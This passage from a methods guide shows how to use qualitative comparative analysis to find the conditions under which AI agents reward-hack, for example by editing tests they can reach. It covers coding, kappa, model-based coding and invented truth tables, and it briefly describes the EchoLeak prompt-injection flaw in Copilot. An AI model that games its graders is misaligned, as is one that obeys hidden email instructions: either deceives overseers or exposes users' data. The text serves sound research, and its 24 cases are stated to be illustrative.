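A fuzzy score also allows degrees, which suits a condition such as length. To score how far each case belongs to the set of long tasks, a researcher might give 0 to tasks that a skilled person could finish within 15 minutes, 0.33 to those taking up to two hours, 0.67 to those taking up to eight hours, and 1 to anything longer. A bug fix that would take a programmer three hours scores 0.67, so it is more in the set than out of it. The scale omits 0.5, the dividing line, so that every case falls on one side or the other.

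The score of 0.67 is the degree to which a three-hour task counts as long. It is not a probability, because the three hours are not in doubt. It is also not just the time on a different scale, since tasks of 20 and 200 hours are both plainly long and both score 1. The cut-offs should have a reason from outside the data, such as eight hours being a working day, and should not be chosen to give the neatest result.

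Fuzzy scores are unsuitable for recording missing information. If a report doesn't indicate whether the system could edit its tests, a score of 0.5 would mean that the grader was half exposed, and the coder has no evidence for that.

### Absent and not reported

Coders need a separate "not reported" code. They should use "absent" only when there is evidence that the condition was absent, such as a statement that the tests ran on another machine.

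If coders record a feature as absent whenever a report doesn't mention it, most of the errors will be in the honest cases. People who write about gaming usually explain how the system did it, so they mention that it could edit the tests, while people who report an honest success have little reason to describe file permissions. Exposed graders would then appear in the records of gaming cases but not honest ones, even if every system in the study had the same access.

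Missing information can create a lot of work, as a study in medicine shows. Kahwati, Jacobs and colleagues (2016), in *Using qualitative comparative analysis in a systematic review of a complex intervention*, applied QCA to a finished review of programmes that help patients take their medicines as prescribed. They dropped seven of the review's 67 studies because these concerned policies or health systems. In 34 of the remaining 60, the programme had improved adherence, meaning that at least one measure of it was significantly better than under usual care. They considered fuzzy scores, which would have recorded the degree of improvement, but the studies measured adherence in many ways, and no outside standard separated a slight improvement from a large one.

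Kahwati and colleagues looked for two kinds of cause. One analysis covered nine techniques for changing behaviour, such as giving patients information or building their confidence. The other covered five practical features, including who delivered the programme and how long it lasted. They planned to use tables of this information that the review team had already extracted, but the tables had too little detail to calibrate most of the conditions, so they went back to the original papers for nearly all the studies.

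Some of the papers were also vague. When a paper did not say how long patients had spent in a programme, the researchers assumed an average length for a clinic visit or telephone call. The review team had coded each technique as "yes", "no" or "unclear". Kahwati's team treated "unclear" as absent in the main analysis, then repeated the analysis treating it as present.

That check is sensible, but it recodes all the unclear programmes the same way, when some probably used the technique and others did not. A researcher who keeps "not reported" as a separate code can also try coding some of them as having used the technique and the rest as not having used it.

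The analyses found seven combinations of techniques and four combinations of practical features that usually or always went with better adherence. The most common combination, giving patients information and building their confidence, appeared in 17 programmes, all of them successful. Giving information, taken alone, also looked necessary for success, but 57 of the 60 programmes did it, so it would have looked necessary for almost any outcome. The score-trained condition could cause the same problem in a study of recent language models if nearly all of them have had such training.

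The cut-off also affected the results. In the main analysis, a programme counted as high exposure if patients spent at least 120 minutes in it, and the combinations of practical features accounted for 56 per cent of the successful programmes. A cut-off of 60 minutes raised that share to 68 per cent, and one of 240 minutes lowered it to 53 per cent.

Kahwati and colleagues suspected that thin descriptions in published studies might be the biggest obstacle to using QCA in this way. The obstacle is probably larger for reports of gaming, because blog posts aren't expected to include details such as an agent's permissions, while medical journals at least expect authors to describe their methods.

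### Filling the gaps

Coders can fill some gaps by inference. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) classifies entries in the AI Incident Database by the system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of the failure. Coders mark each label as "known" or "potential", link it to the passages that support it and explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were "potential". Because the labels are marked, others can repeat an analysis using only the known ones.

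A comparative study could adopt the marks and the links to passages. But the coders in this scheme also look up similar incidents to help them decide on the likely technology and cause. That may be reasonable in a catalogue, where an informed guess is better than an empty field. It would make a comparison circular, because using one case to code another makes the two look alike.

A better solution is for reports to include more information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell and colleagues, lists what investigators need: activity logs, details of the system and details of its tools. The logs include the prompts, the model's written reasoning and its actions, and would show whether the instructions ruled out an exploit. System details include the exact version and how the developers trained it, which a coder needs to judge the score-trained condition. Tool details would often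 show whether the grader was exposed. Ezell's team recommends putting the less sensitive information in the report, with the logs redacted where necessary, and keeping the rest for investigators.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices described what had happened, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them and complied anyway. Someone with the logs and the model's reasoning might be able to tell.

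Researchers can also write to the people who ran the system. Jurisch and colleagues recommend involving the original authors, who know more than they published, but caution that doing so takes longer and often lowers agreement between coders. Narrow factual questions ("Could the agent write to the test directory?") are likely to work better than asking what caused the gaming, since the authors may already favour one explanation. Researchers should also write to the teams behind negative cases, or the positive cases will end up with better records.

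It is best to write a report soon after the incident, while the logs still exist. When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* was written, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its policies. An old anecdote may depend entirely on someone's memory.

Some reports will still have too little detail to use. Melegati and Wang describe a case survey of company mergers that required at least two pages on the business and human issues. For gaming, a minimum number of answered questions, perhaps four of the six, would be fairer than a minimum length, because one technical paragraph can answer several of them. The same minimum has to apply to positive and negative cases.

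### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders who agree on 80 per cent of reports may be applying the codebook well, or they may both be giving the commonest answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 50 reports and decide whether the grader was exposed in each. Each coder answers "present" for 25 reports and "absent" for 25. They agree on 40 reports, so observed agreement is 0.80. If they had answered at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "present" for about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the reports and "absent" for another 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. On a common scale, this is at the top of the moderate range (0.41 to 0.60), just below the substantial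 range (0.61 to 0.80).

Suppose the question is whether the system was score-trained, and each coder answers "present" for 45 of the 50 reports. They again agree on 40, all of them "present". Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. The coders agree as often as before, but they never agree that a system lacked the training. Researchers should publish the counts along with kappa for each condition, because a good average across conditions could hide one that coders cannot judge reliably.

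Coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their differences. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and two people independently coded a random sample of 150 before any discussion. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed, which is closer to what a study of gaming has to code. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) report a kappa of 0.84 for 150 failures of AI systems, but they calculated it after two rounds of reconciliation, so it partly measures how well the coders settled their disagreements.

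Coders can practise on a pilot sample as long as they test their agreement afterwards. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes how two raters coded about a fifth of 156 incidents, compared their answers and improved the rules. After engineers had coded the incidents with the revised rules, a second coding of 31 gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The interval is likely to be at least as wide in a study with only a few dozen cases.

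People can agree fairly well on the outcome when they have a complete transcript. Three software engineers checked the transcripts for TRACE, and Deshpande and colleagues report a kappa of 0.776 on whether reward hacking had occurred. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two careful coders who rely on the same mistaken summary of the boat race will both record the wrong platform.

### Coding by language models

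Language models can read far more reports than people can, and researchers already use them to code AI incidents. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo coded 1,060 incidents for the actions people took to repair the harm and who took them. When checked against human codes for 200 of the incidents, it was 87 per cent accurate on the actions and 79 per cent on the people involved. The human coders had agreed with each other at rates of 93 and 90 per cent.

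A study of gaming could use a model to code the outcome, the conditions or both. Models have had mixed results in coding the outcome. GPT-5.2, the best model on TRACE in early 2026, scored 63 per cent at detecting reward hacking when it saw transcripts in groups and 45 per cent when it saw them singly. In October, Quan and colleagues reported accuracy above 93 per cent for their best detectors. But four of the models they tested were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on transcripts in which an agent used tools over many turns, which are the cases that matter most here. They used fairly cheap models, and the strongest available in December 2026 would probably do better.

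METR uses a model for a narrower job in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Each incident first receives one of four grades for how far the agent exceeded its task and one of four for how far it deceived people. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incident more finely within those grades. This limits the effect of a bad judgement, but METR mentions no comparison with human graders in its account of the grading. Seven of the 44 incidents involve Opus 4.7. Models used as judges tend to favour their own output, so it would be safer to have a different company's model grade those seven. The scores describe how serious the behaviour was, so they could help to code an outcome but not a condition.

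The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) relies more heavily on models, which classify every report in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight models each coded the same 10 incidents. Agreement between the experts was low, with a weighted kappa (which penalises near misses less than large differences) of 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Several models scored above 0.31 on severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the level of risk.

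The team then rewrote the instructions for the level of risk, based on an analysis of the models' errors. On all five classifications, Claude Opus 4.6 with the new instructions agreed with the experts' joint answers at least as closely as two individual experts agreed with each other. But the team tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents, so the result may overstate how well the models would do on new ones. The comparison also favours the models because joint answers usually contain fewer slips than individual ones, which makes them easier to match. The tracker's website describes its agreement with experts as comparable to that between two experts, but advises users to treat any trends as indicative. MIT plans a larger study with a separate set of incidents for checking.

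*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* also uses agreement between people as the standard for a model. In that 2026 study, one model and one human rater agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1.0. The researchers suspected that labels had leaked during the rating and did not rely on the figure. For a stronger test, they recommend at least a second run, a second model and five human raters for each topic.

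Researchers can also check a model's answers against those of other models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models independently classify 6,639 incidents and treated disagreement among them as a sign that an incident was ambiguous. This is an easy way to find reports that need a human reader, but it will miss errors that all three models make, which are quite likely when the models have learned from much the same text.

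A QCA of 40 cases and six conditions requires only 240 codes. Two people can and should assign them, because one wrong code can put a case under the wrong combination of conditions. A model is more useful as a third coder whose disagreements prompt another look. It could also search large sets of transcripts for possible negative cases, which people could then check.

If a larger study relies on a model to code reports, the researcher should write its instructions using one set of reports and test them on another. The test set should include both short anecdotes and detailed system cards, and two people should code it before seeing the model's answers. The researcher can then compare the model's answers with theirs separately for each condition and each kind of report, and run the model more than once to check its consistency. In MIT's pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer to the same question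 94 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the cheaper Haiku 4.5.

The test should also check whether the model answers "not reported" when a report leaves something out. The boat race probably appears many times in the model's training data, so the model may fill a gap in one report with details from another. Requiring it to quote the passage behind each answer makes this easier to catch. A good trial is to delete the sentence about file permissions from a few reports and see whether the model changes its answer to "not reported".

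## Finding combinations with a truth table

Once every case has a code for each condition and for the outcome, finding combinations is mostly counting. The example below uses 24 invented cases to illustrate the counting, so its results are not evidence about real AI systems.

Each case is one language-model agent on one task under one way of scoring, and the outcome is whether the agent gamed the task. The example uses three conditions from the codebook: exposed grader (G), blocked task (B) and score-trained (T). Each is either present (1) or absent (0).

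A truth table has a row for every possible combination of conditions, even if no case has it. Each extra condition doubles the number of rows. Three conditions give eight rows, but all six conditions in the codebook would give 64, and at least 40 of those would be empty with 24 cases.

| G | B | T | Cases | Gaming cases | Share gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
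| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Row 101, for example, contains five score-trained agents that could reach the grader on a task they could have done honestly, and four of them gamed it.

### Is any condition necessary?

Rubinson and Ragin test for necessary conditions before they look at combinations. They ask what share of the cases with the outcome also had the condition:

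consistency of necessity = gaming cases with the condition / all gaming cases

All 14 gaming cases had an exposed grader, so the consistency of that condition is 14/14, or 1.00. Consistency is 9/14 (0.64) for a blocked task and 10/14 (0.71) for a score-trained system. Rubinson and Ragin describe a condition as "almost always necessary" if its consistency is above 0.9, and only the exposed grader meets that threshold.

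A condition that nearly every case has would also pass the test. In Kahwati's review of medicine programmes, giving patients information passed in this way. There is less reason to doubt the exposed grader, because six of the 24 agents had no access to their graders and none of those six gamed the task. But all six had tasks they could do honestly, so the example includes no agent with a blocked task and an inaccessible grader, which causes a problem later.

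To find out whether a condition is sufficient, the researcher divides by a different total:

consistency of sufficiency = gaming cases with the condition / all cases with the condition

Of the 18 agents with an exposed grader, 14 gamed the task. That proportion, 0.78, is just below the usual cut-off of 0.80, so the exposed grader is necessary but not sufficient.

The small gap between 0.78 and 0.80 means little. Three more gaming cases in row 111 would raise the figure to 17/21, or 0.81, without adding any evidence about the effect of an exposed grader alone. That evidence is in row 100, where only one of the four agents gamed the task. This is why a researcher using QCA applies the cut-off to each row separately before merging any of them.

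### Pairing the rows

Rubinson and Ragin recommend a cut-off of at least 0.80 for aggregates such as countries, and at least 0.75 for individual people, who vary more. Small studies often use 0.90 or higher. An AI agent on a task fits neither category, so the choice is a matter of judgement. With a cut-off of 0.80, rows 111, 110 and 101 count as leading to gaming, though row 101 is exactly at the cut-off.

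The number of cases in a row matters as well as the share of them that show gaming. Ragin (2006), in *Set Relations in Social Research*, points out that most social scientists would find 17 cases out of 20 more convincing than three out of three. If agents gamed their tasks 65 per cent of the time whatever their conditions, there would be about a 27 per cent chance that three agents picked at random had all gamed, so the perfect score in row 110 could easily be luck.

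The next step is to simplify by merging rows that have the same outcome and differ in only one condition. Rows 111 and 110 both lead to gaming and differ only in whether the system was score-trained. Score training therefore makes no difference when the grader is exposed and the task is blocked, so the two rows merge into "G and B". Rows 111 and 101 differ only in whether the task was blocked, so they merge into "G and T". A row can be merged more than once. Rows 110 and 101 cannot merge with each other because they differ in two conditions.

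Nothing more can be merged, so the result is "G and B, or G and T". This means an agent games the task if it can reach its grader and either the honest route is blocked or its developers trained it on automatic scores. With more conditions, pairing by hand becomes tedious, so software does it using a procedure engineers developed to simplify electrical circuits.

Coverage measures how much of the gaming a combination accounts for:

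coverage = gaming cases with the combination / all gaming cases

| Combination | Cases | Gaming cases | Consistency | Coverage | Unique coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G and B | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 3/14 = 0.21 |
| G and T | 11 | 10 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Either | 14 | 13 | 13/14 = 0.93 | 13/14 = 0.93 | – |

Unique coverage counts only the gaming cases that no other combination explains. The six cases in row 111 fit both combinations, so they count towards each combination's coverage but not its unique coverage. The overall consistency and coverage are equal because the number of cases that fit the result happens to be the same as the number that involved gaming, which is 14.

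Real studies seldom explain this much. Rubinson and Ragin analysed interviews with 39 Mexican women whom US authorities had caught crossing the border and sent back. They wanted to know which women intended to try again. Using four conditions, they found one combination: little education, no job, strong ties to the United States and long experience of crossing. Its consistency was 0.99, but its coverage was only 0.27. When they added two conditions about how hard the last journey had been, they found four combinations that together raised coverage to 0.55, though one described only two women.

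Strong ties to the United States appeared in all four combinations but were not a necessary condition. Their consistency of necessity was 0.85, because some women without strong ties also intended to cross, and none of the four combinations covered them. Similarly, a researcher who found an exposed grader in every combination would need to check the gaming cases that no combination covers before calling an exposed grader necessary.

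### When membership is a matter of degree

The same measures work with fuzzy scores. A case's score in a combination is the lowest of its scores in the separate conditions, since a case cannot belong to "exposed grader and long task" more than it belongs to "long task". If X is a case's score in the combination and Y its score in the outcome, then:

consistency of sufficiency = sum of min(X, Y) / sum of X

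coverage = sum of min(X, Y) / sum of Y

Here min(X, Y) is the smaller of the two scores, and the sums run over all the cases. If every score is 0 or 1, the smaller is 1 only when a case has both the combination and the outcome, so the formulas give the same answers as counting cases.

Four more invented cases show the arithmetic. The outcome is now the degree to which an agent games the task habitually.

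| Case | Exposed grader | Long task | Both (X) | Habitual gaming (Y) | min(X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

Consistency is 1.67/2.00, or 0.835, and coverage is 1.67/2.33, or 0.72. Only case 2 lowers consistency, because it has the combination to a greater degree than the outcome. Cases 1 and 4 have the outcome, gaming, to a greater degree than the combination. This lowers coverage but is not evidence against the combination being sufficient, since other causes may also produce gaming.

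Taking the smaller score keeps the penalty in proportion to the size of the mismatch. In Ragin's example of 12 countries, one scores 1.0 in the condition and 0.9 in the outcome, and the others all fit perfectly. A simpler measure that counts this country as a complete failure gives a consistency of 0.80, while the formula with minimum scores gives 0.98. If the country's outcome score were only 0.3, the formula would give 0.86.

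To build a truth table from fuzzy scores, the researcher places each case in the row where its score is above 0.5. Each case has exactly one such row unless it scores exactly 0.5 on a condition. When there are many cases, *Fuzzy Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis* suggests treating rows with only one or two cases as empty. In a study of a few dozen gaming reports, this would probably exclude too many cases.

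Thomann and Maggetti (2017) warn in *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* that, with fuzzy scores, a combination's consistency will be artificially high if most cases score close to 0 in it. A researcher should therefore check how the scores are spread before trusting a high consistency.

### Rows with mixed results

In rows 101 and 100, some agents gamed the task and others with the same codes did not. QCA researchers call such rows contradictory. Baumgartner (2014), in *Parsimony and Causality*, considers the name very misleading, because nothing in the row contradicts anything else. Such a row only shows that the combination does not guarantee either outcome.

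It is still worth finding out why cases with the same codes turned out differently. Rubinson and Ragin suggest that the cause may be chance, a coding error, or a condition missing from the table. The researcher has to go back to the reports to decide which it is.

Suppose the instructions told the one honest agent in row 101 not to touch the tests, but didn't tell the other four. Explicit prohibition is already in the codebook, so the researcher could add it as a fourth condition. The table would then have 16 rows for the same 24 cases, and more of the rows would be empty. If a researcher keeps adding conditions, each case ends up in its own row and the analysis only describes the cases one by one. Adding a condition can also mean dropping cases. Rubinson and Ragin left income out of their study because they would have had to drop seven more women whose answers were missing or unclear.

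*Using qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in systematic reviews of complex interventions* (Thomas, O'Mara-Eves and Brunton, 2014) lists eight ways to deal with a mixed row. Several involve returning to the evidence, for example to recheck the codes or to consider whether the cases are too different to compare. Others apply a fixed rule, such as treating the row as unclear and coding it 0, or coding it to match the majority of its cases.

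The researcher may be tempted to adjust the codes until the problem disappears. The honest agent in row 101 may never have opened the test file, so the researcher could code its grader as not exposed. The one gaming agent in row 100 may have struggled, so the researcher could code its task as blocked. These changes would move the honest agent to row 001 and the gaming agent to row 110. The result would still be "G and B, or G and T", but its consistency and coverage would both rise from 13/14 to 14/14.

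Neither change is legitimate. Under the codebook, the coding depends on whether the system *could* see or change the grader, and cheating does not count as evidence that a task was too hard. A researcher may revise a definition for a reason that does not depend on which systems gamed the task, but should then recode all 24 cases and publish the original table as well as the new one. If the reports contain no explanation for a mixed row, the researcher should leave it mixed.

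### What to do with the empty rows

In the example, every case with a blocked task also has an exposed grader, so rows 011 and 010 are empty. The pairing above used only rows that contain cases, which amounts to assuming that agents in the empty rows would not game their tasks. Researchers call the result the conservative solution, or sometimes the complex solution.

They can instead let an empty row count as gaming whenever that makes the answer shorter. In the example, all four rows with a blocked task (111, 110, 011 and 010) then count as gaming. These rows cover every combination of G and T, so both conditions drop out and only B is left. Row 101 still merges with row 111 to give "G and T". The answer becomes "B, or G and T", which is called the parsimonious solution.

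According to this answer, a blocked task is enough to produce gaming even if the agent cannot see or change its grader, but none of the 24 agents was in that position. Consistency and coverage do not reveal this problem because they depend only on observed cases. Each is 13/14 for both solutions.

The intermediate solution uses only some of the empty rows. The researcher first states whether they expect each condition to promote the outcome when it is present, when it is absent, or in neither case. An empty row can then help to simplify an observed row only if, given these expectations, the outcome should be at least as likely in the empty row as in the observed one.

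A researcher could reasonably expect all three conditions in the example to encourage gaming. The empty rows lack an exposed grader, so agents in them should be less likely to game than the agents in rows 111 and 110. The researcher therefore cannot use the empty rows, and the intermediate solution is the same as the conservative one. A researcher with no expectation about the exposed grader could use them and would arrive at "B, or G and T".

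All three solutions differ in a real study by Olav Stokke, which Cooper and Glaesser (2015), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, re-examine. Stokke studied ten attempts to shame fishing interests into protecting stocks of cod and krill. He used five conditions:

- whether official scientific advice backed the critics
- whether the behaviour broke an agreed conservation measure
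- whether the target needed future deals under the same agreement
- whether changing course was inconvenient for the target
- whether refusing would have political costs at home

The ten attempts fill only eight of the 32 possible rows. One combination in the conservative solution consists of scientific advice, a need for future deals, inconvenient compliance and political costs at home. Ragin argued that inconvenience can hardly help an attempt at shaming, so the same attempt should also have worked if compliance had been easy. That assumption fills an empty row and removes inconvenience from the combination. In the intermediate solution, shaming works if the critics have scientific advice behind them and either compliance is convenient or the target both needs future deals and faces political costs at home.

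The parsimonious solution drops scientific advice. To reach it, the software has to count 16 of the 24 empty rows as successes. Ten of those 16 describe critics without scientific advice, although every successful attempt in the data had such advice. Cooper and Glaesser also mention that a second parsimonious solution fits the same table, though the software does not normally show it.

### Which solution to report

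Ragin and Sonnett (2004), in *Between Complexity and Parsimony*, argue that an empty row is a thought experiment and that researchers have to defend the result they assume for it. They imagine a table in which all six countries with generous welfare states have both strong left-wing parties and strong unions, and no country has a strong left without strong unions. The shortest explanation, that a strong left produces a generous welfare state, assumes that a country with a strong left and weak unions would have one too. However, unions may be central to how such welfare states come about.

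Circuit designers call an empty row a "don't care" because how a circuit would respond to an input it never receives doesn't matter to them. Ragin and Sonnett reply that in social research "we do care", because a country with a strong left and weak unions, for example, might exist one day.

Their argument applies directly to gaming. Anyone who reports that a blocked task is sufficient should explain how an agent could game a grader it cannot see. The padded recommendation letter and Bird and Layzell's radio circuit show that this is possible in principle. But most impossible coding tasks probably offer no way to do it, and an agent that could not see the tests might simply fail. Nobody is likely to report such a failure, which may be why a row like this would be empty in a real study.

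Baumgartner argues for the parsimonious solution on the grounds that causes have to make a difference. Suppose that every country with a high national income, strong left-wing parties and a small foreign population has a high level of education. Then every such country with a blond prime minister also has a high level of education. The longer combination is still sufficient, but the prime minister's hair colour doesn't affect education. A solution that contains a removable condition may therefore include something that is not a cause.

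On this view, "G and B" has the same fault. It implies that the exposed grader matters when the task is blocked, but all nine agents with blocked tasks had exposed graders, and all nine gamed. Comparing these agents therefore can't show whether the grader made a difference.

Baumgartner supports the argument with a test. He invents a set of causes, works out every combination of factors they could produce, and checks which solution recovers them. In his example, a high level of education has two causes, a high share of native population and a high national income. A high share of native population also produces strong left-wing parties, as do strong unions, but neither parties nor unions affect education. The conservative solution includes both parties and unions even though the data are free of errors. Only the parsimonious solution contains just the two real causes.

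He acknowledges a serious problem with how QCA reaches that answer. The software has to assume cases that the invented causes make impossible, such as a large native population without a strong left. In another example from the literature, a study of thrombosis that includes sex, pregnancy and the contraceptive pill, the software will at some point assume a pregnant man.

Baumgartner's own method, Coincidence Analysis, avoids those assumptions. It removes a condition from a combination and checks whether any observed case meets the remaining conditions but lacks the outcome. If none does, it leaves the condition out. In the gaming example, it drops G from "G and B" because all nine agents with blocked tasks gamed. With the same 0.80 cut-off, "G and T" has to stay whole, because only 14 of the 18 agents with G gamed (0.78), and only 10 of the 15 with T (0.67). The answer is again "B, or G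 and T", this time without any guess about the empty rows.

Thomann and Maggetti's account of the dispute helps explain why it persists. Each side thinks the other's solution is too strong a claim. If a solution describes which cases would have the outcome, "B" is the stronger claim, because it also covers agents with hidden graders. If a solution lists causes, "G and B" is the stronger claim, because it names an extra cause. Each side is right on its own reading, and both readings go beyond the 24 cases at the same point.

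Rubinson and Ragin recommend explaining the honest cases separately, and doing so makes the disagreement sharper. Ten of the 24 agents did not game their tasks. All the agents in rows 001 and 000 were honest, as were 75 per cent of those in row 100, which is below the cut-off. The conservative solution is that agents behave honestly if the grader is hidden and the task is not blocked, which covers six of the ten honest agents. If the empty rows may count as honest, the solution shortens to "the grader is hidden".

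A researcher who reported both parsimonious solutions would have assumed both that agents in the empty rows game their tasks and that they do not. Cooper and Glaesser demonstrate the same contradiction in a table they invented. To prevent it, Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann propose never assuming the outcome in an empty row that lacks a necessary condition. The exposed grader was necessary for gaming in the example, so their rule would stop a researcher from counting rows 011 and 010 as gaming.

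Cooper and Glaesser object that the necessary condition is itself inferred from a table with missing rows. Here, the exposed grader looks necessary only because nobody observed an agent with a hidden grader and a blocked task, so we can't use that apparent necessity to predict what such an agent would do.

Rubinson and Ragin recommend reporting the parsimonious solution and at least one other. They generally prefer the intermediate solution when earlier research gives grounds for expectations, and the conservative one when it does not. For a study of gaming, the intermediate solution seems better as the main result, because many readers would take the parsimonious one, "a blocked task is enough", as a prediction and might conclude that hiding the tests is pointless. But the researcher should say that the cases do not show whether hiding the tests helps when a task is impossible. Unlike a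 historian, an AI researcher can often create the missing case, by giving an agent an impossible task with the tests on a machine it cannot reach.

### A real example: 12 breastfeeding trials

Thomas and colleagues used QCA to combine published studies, which a study of gaming reports would also have to do. They took 12 trials of programmes to encourage breastfeeding from a much larger review of public health projects that involved local communities. All but one of the programmes had worked to some degree, so they tried to explain why some were *highly* effective.

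They began with three conditions: whether the community had identified the health need, whether its members had helped design the programme, and whether lay people had delivered it. In the larger review, each of these had a statistically significant effect on health behaviour. But the conditions did not explain the results of the 12 trials. Two of the truth table's eight rows were empty and four contained a single trial. Only one row passed the cut-off of 0.75, and it contained a single trial.

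Thomas and colleagues then went back to the 12 studies to look for better conditions and settled on two. A programme was intensive if it had frequent contact with women just before and after the birth. It was high quality if it had features such as trained staff, a convenient location and support that women could adapt to their needs. With these two conditions, three of the four possible rows passed, and the researchers concluded that either high intensity or high quality was enough for a programme to be highly effective.

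The evidence that intensity matters is fairly good. The odds ratios, which compare the odds of breastfeeding with and without the programme, ranged from 2.8 to 8.5 in the five intensive programmes. Only one of the other seven programmes had an odds ratio above 2.4.

The evidence for quality alone is much weaker. It comes from one trial, in a row with a reported consistency of exactly 0.75. The trial's odds ratio was 1.75, so under the researchers' scoring rules its outcome score should be no more than 0.67. That score would put the row below the cut-off and leave intensity as the only explanation. Some of the article's other figures do not match its data table either, so its general findings are safer to quote than its exact figures.

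Thomas and colleagues also defined the two conditions after they knew which programmes had done best, and they acknowledge that this makes the analysis more open to bias and harder to replicate. They had reasons for their choices, since intensity came from the theories behind the programmes and quality came partly from principles they had identified elsewhere in the review. But "quality" combined six features, and there are 63 ways to choose one or more of them. With so many possible definitions and only 12 trials, some definition would probably have fitted the results well by luck.

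A researcher who reads 14 gaming transcripts to find something they share runs the same risk. The search is reasonable, because the original conditions may be wrong, but the researcher should test any condition found this way on reports that were not used to find it. That should be easier for gaming than for breastfeeding, since new reports of gaming appear far more often than new trials.

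## Drawing conclusions when only striking successes are reported

In the 24 invented cases, ten agents behaved honestly. A list of anecdotes would leave them out, so a researcher who relied on one would never hear of them.

Fourteen cases remain, in four rows of the truth table, and each row now has a consistency of 1.00. Row 100, in which one agent gamed its task and three did not, looks as reliable as row 111, in which all six did. All four rows have an exposed grader, and together they cover every combination of the other two conditions, so those two conditions drop out. The conservative solution becomes "an exposed grader is sufficient for gaming", although 4 of the 18 agents with exposed graders did their tasks honestly.

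The result gets worse if the researcher lets the software make assumptions about empty rows. With no honest cases to rule out gaming in any row, the software can count all eight as gaming, and every condition drops out. Any condition is then sufficient for gaming, whether the grader is exposed or hidden. Ragin, in *Analytic Induction for Social Research* (2023), calls such results degenerate and explains that a QCA of positive cases alone can yield only the conservative solution.

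The finding that an exposed grader is necessary survives, because the test for necessity uses only the gaming cases.

### The dispute over selecting cases by their outcome

Political scientists have argued for decades about studies that include only positive cases. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objects that researchers who do such studies collect only half the information they need. Their studies can show what the positive cases have in common, but not whether the negative cases have it too.

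In one of Geddes's examples, many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly while their governments tightly controlled workers and unions. The scholars concluded that repressing labour contributes to economic growth. Geddes rated developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the ratings with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Across the developing world, slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones. Repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative.

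Choosing cases by a feature that tends to accompany the outcome can mislead in the same way. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. But East Asian countries grew unusually fast on average, so studying only those countries in effect meant selecting cases by growth. A researcher who took reports only from tests with impossible tasks would run a similar risk.

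Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argue in their 1994 textbook *Designing Social Inquiry* that "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes" of an outcome by studying only cases where it occurred (quoted in Collier and Mahoney, *Insights and Pitfalls*, 1996). They advise against such studies, though they later allow that these can suggest hypotheses.

Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far because it confuses selection bias with the lack of a comparison. Selection bias, in the statistical sense, distorts an estimate of how closely a cause and an outcome vary together. In their illustration, keeping only the cases with high outcomes flattens the slope of the line through the data from 0.77 to 0.18, so the cause looks weaker than it is. A study in which every case has the same outcome cannot suffer from that distortion, because it estimates no slope, but it has no contrasting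 cases to compare. It can still rule out explanations by the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which looks for what all instances of an outcome share, because a condition missing from some of those instances cannot be necessary for the outcome.

They also describe an opposite danger. Researchers who study extreme cases closely are good at finding new explanations, but may then overestimate how much those explanations matter in ordinary cases. People who study a collection of spectacular exploits can easily make the same mistake.

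Ragin answers King, Keohane and Verba with one of their own examples, an invented set of business graduates. Among all the graduates, those who took more accounting courses earned more, but the relationship was much weaker among those earning over $100,000. Ragin replies that 82 per cent of these high earners had taken three or four accounting courses, so someone who studied only them would hardly miss the connection. That is true, but they would not know whether the low earners had taken just as many.

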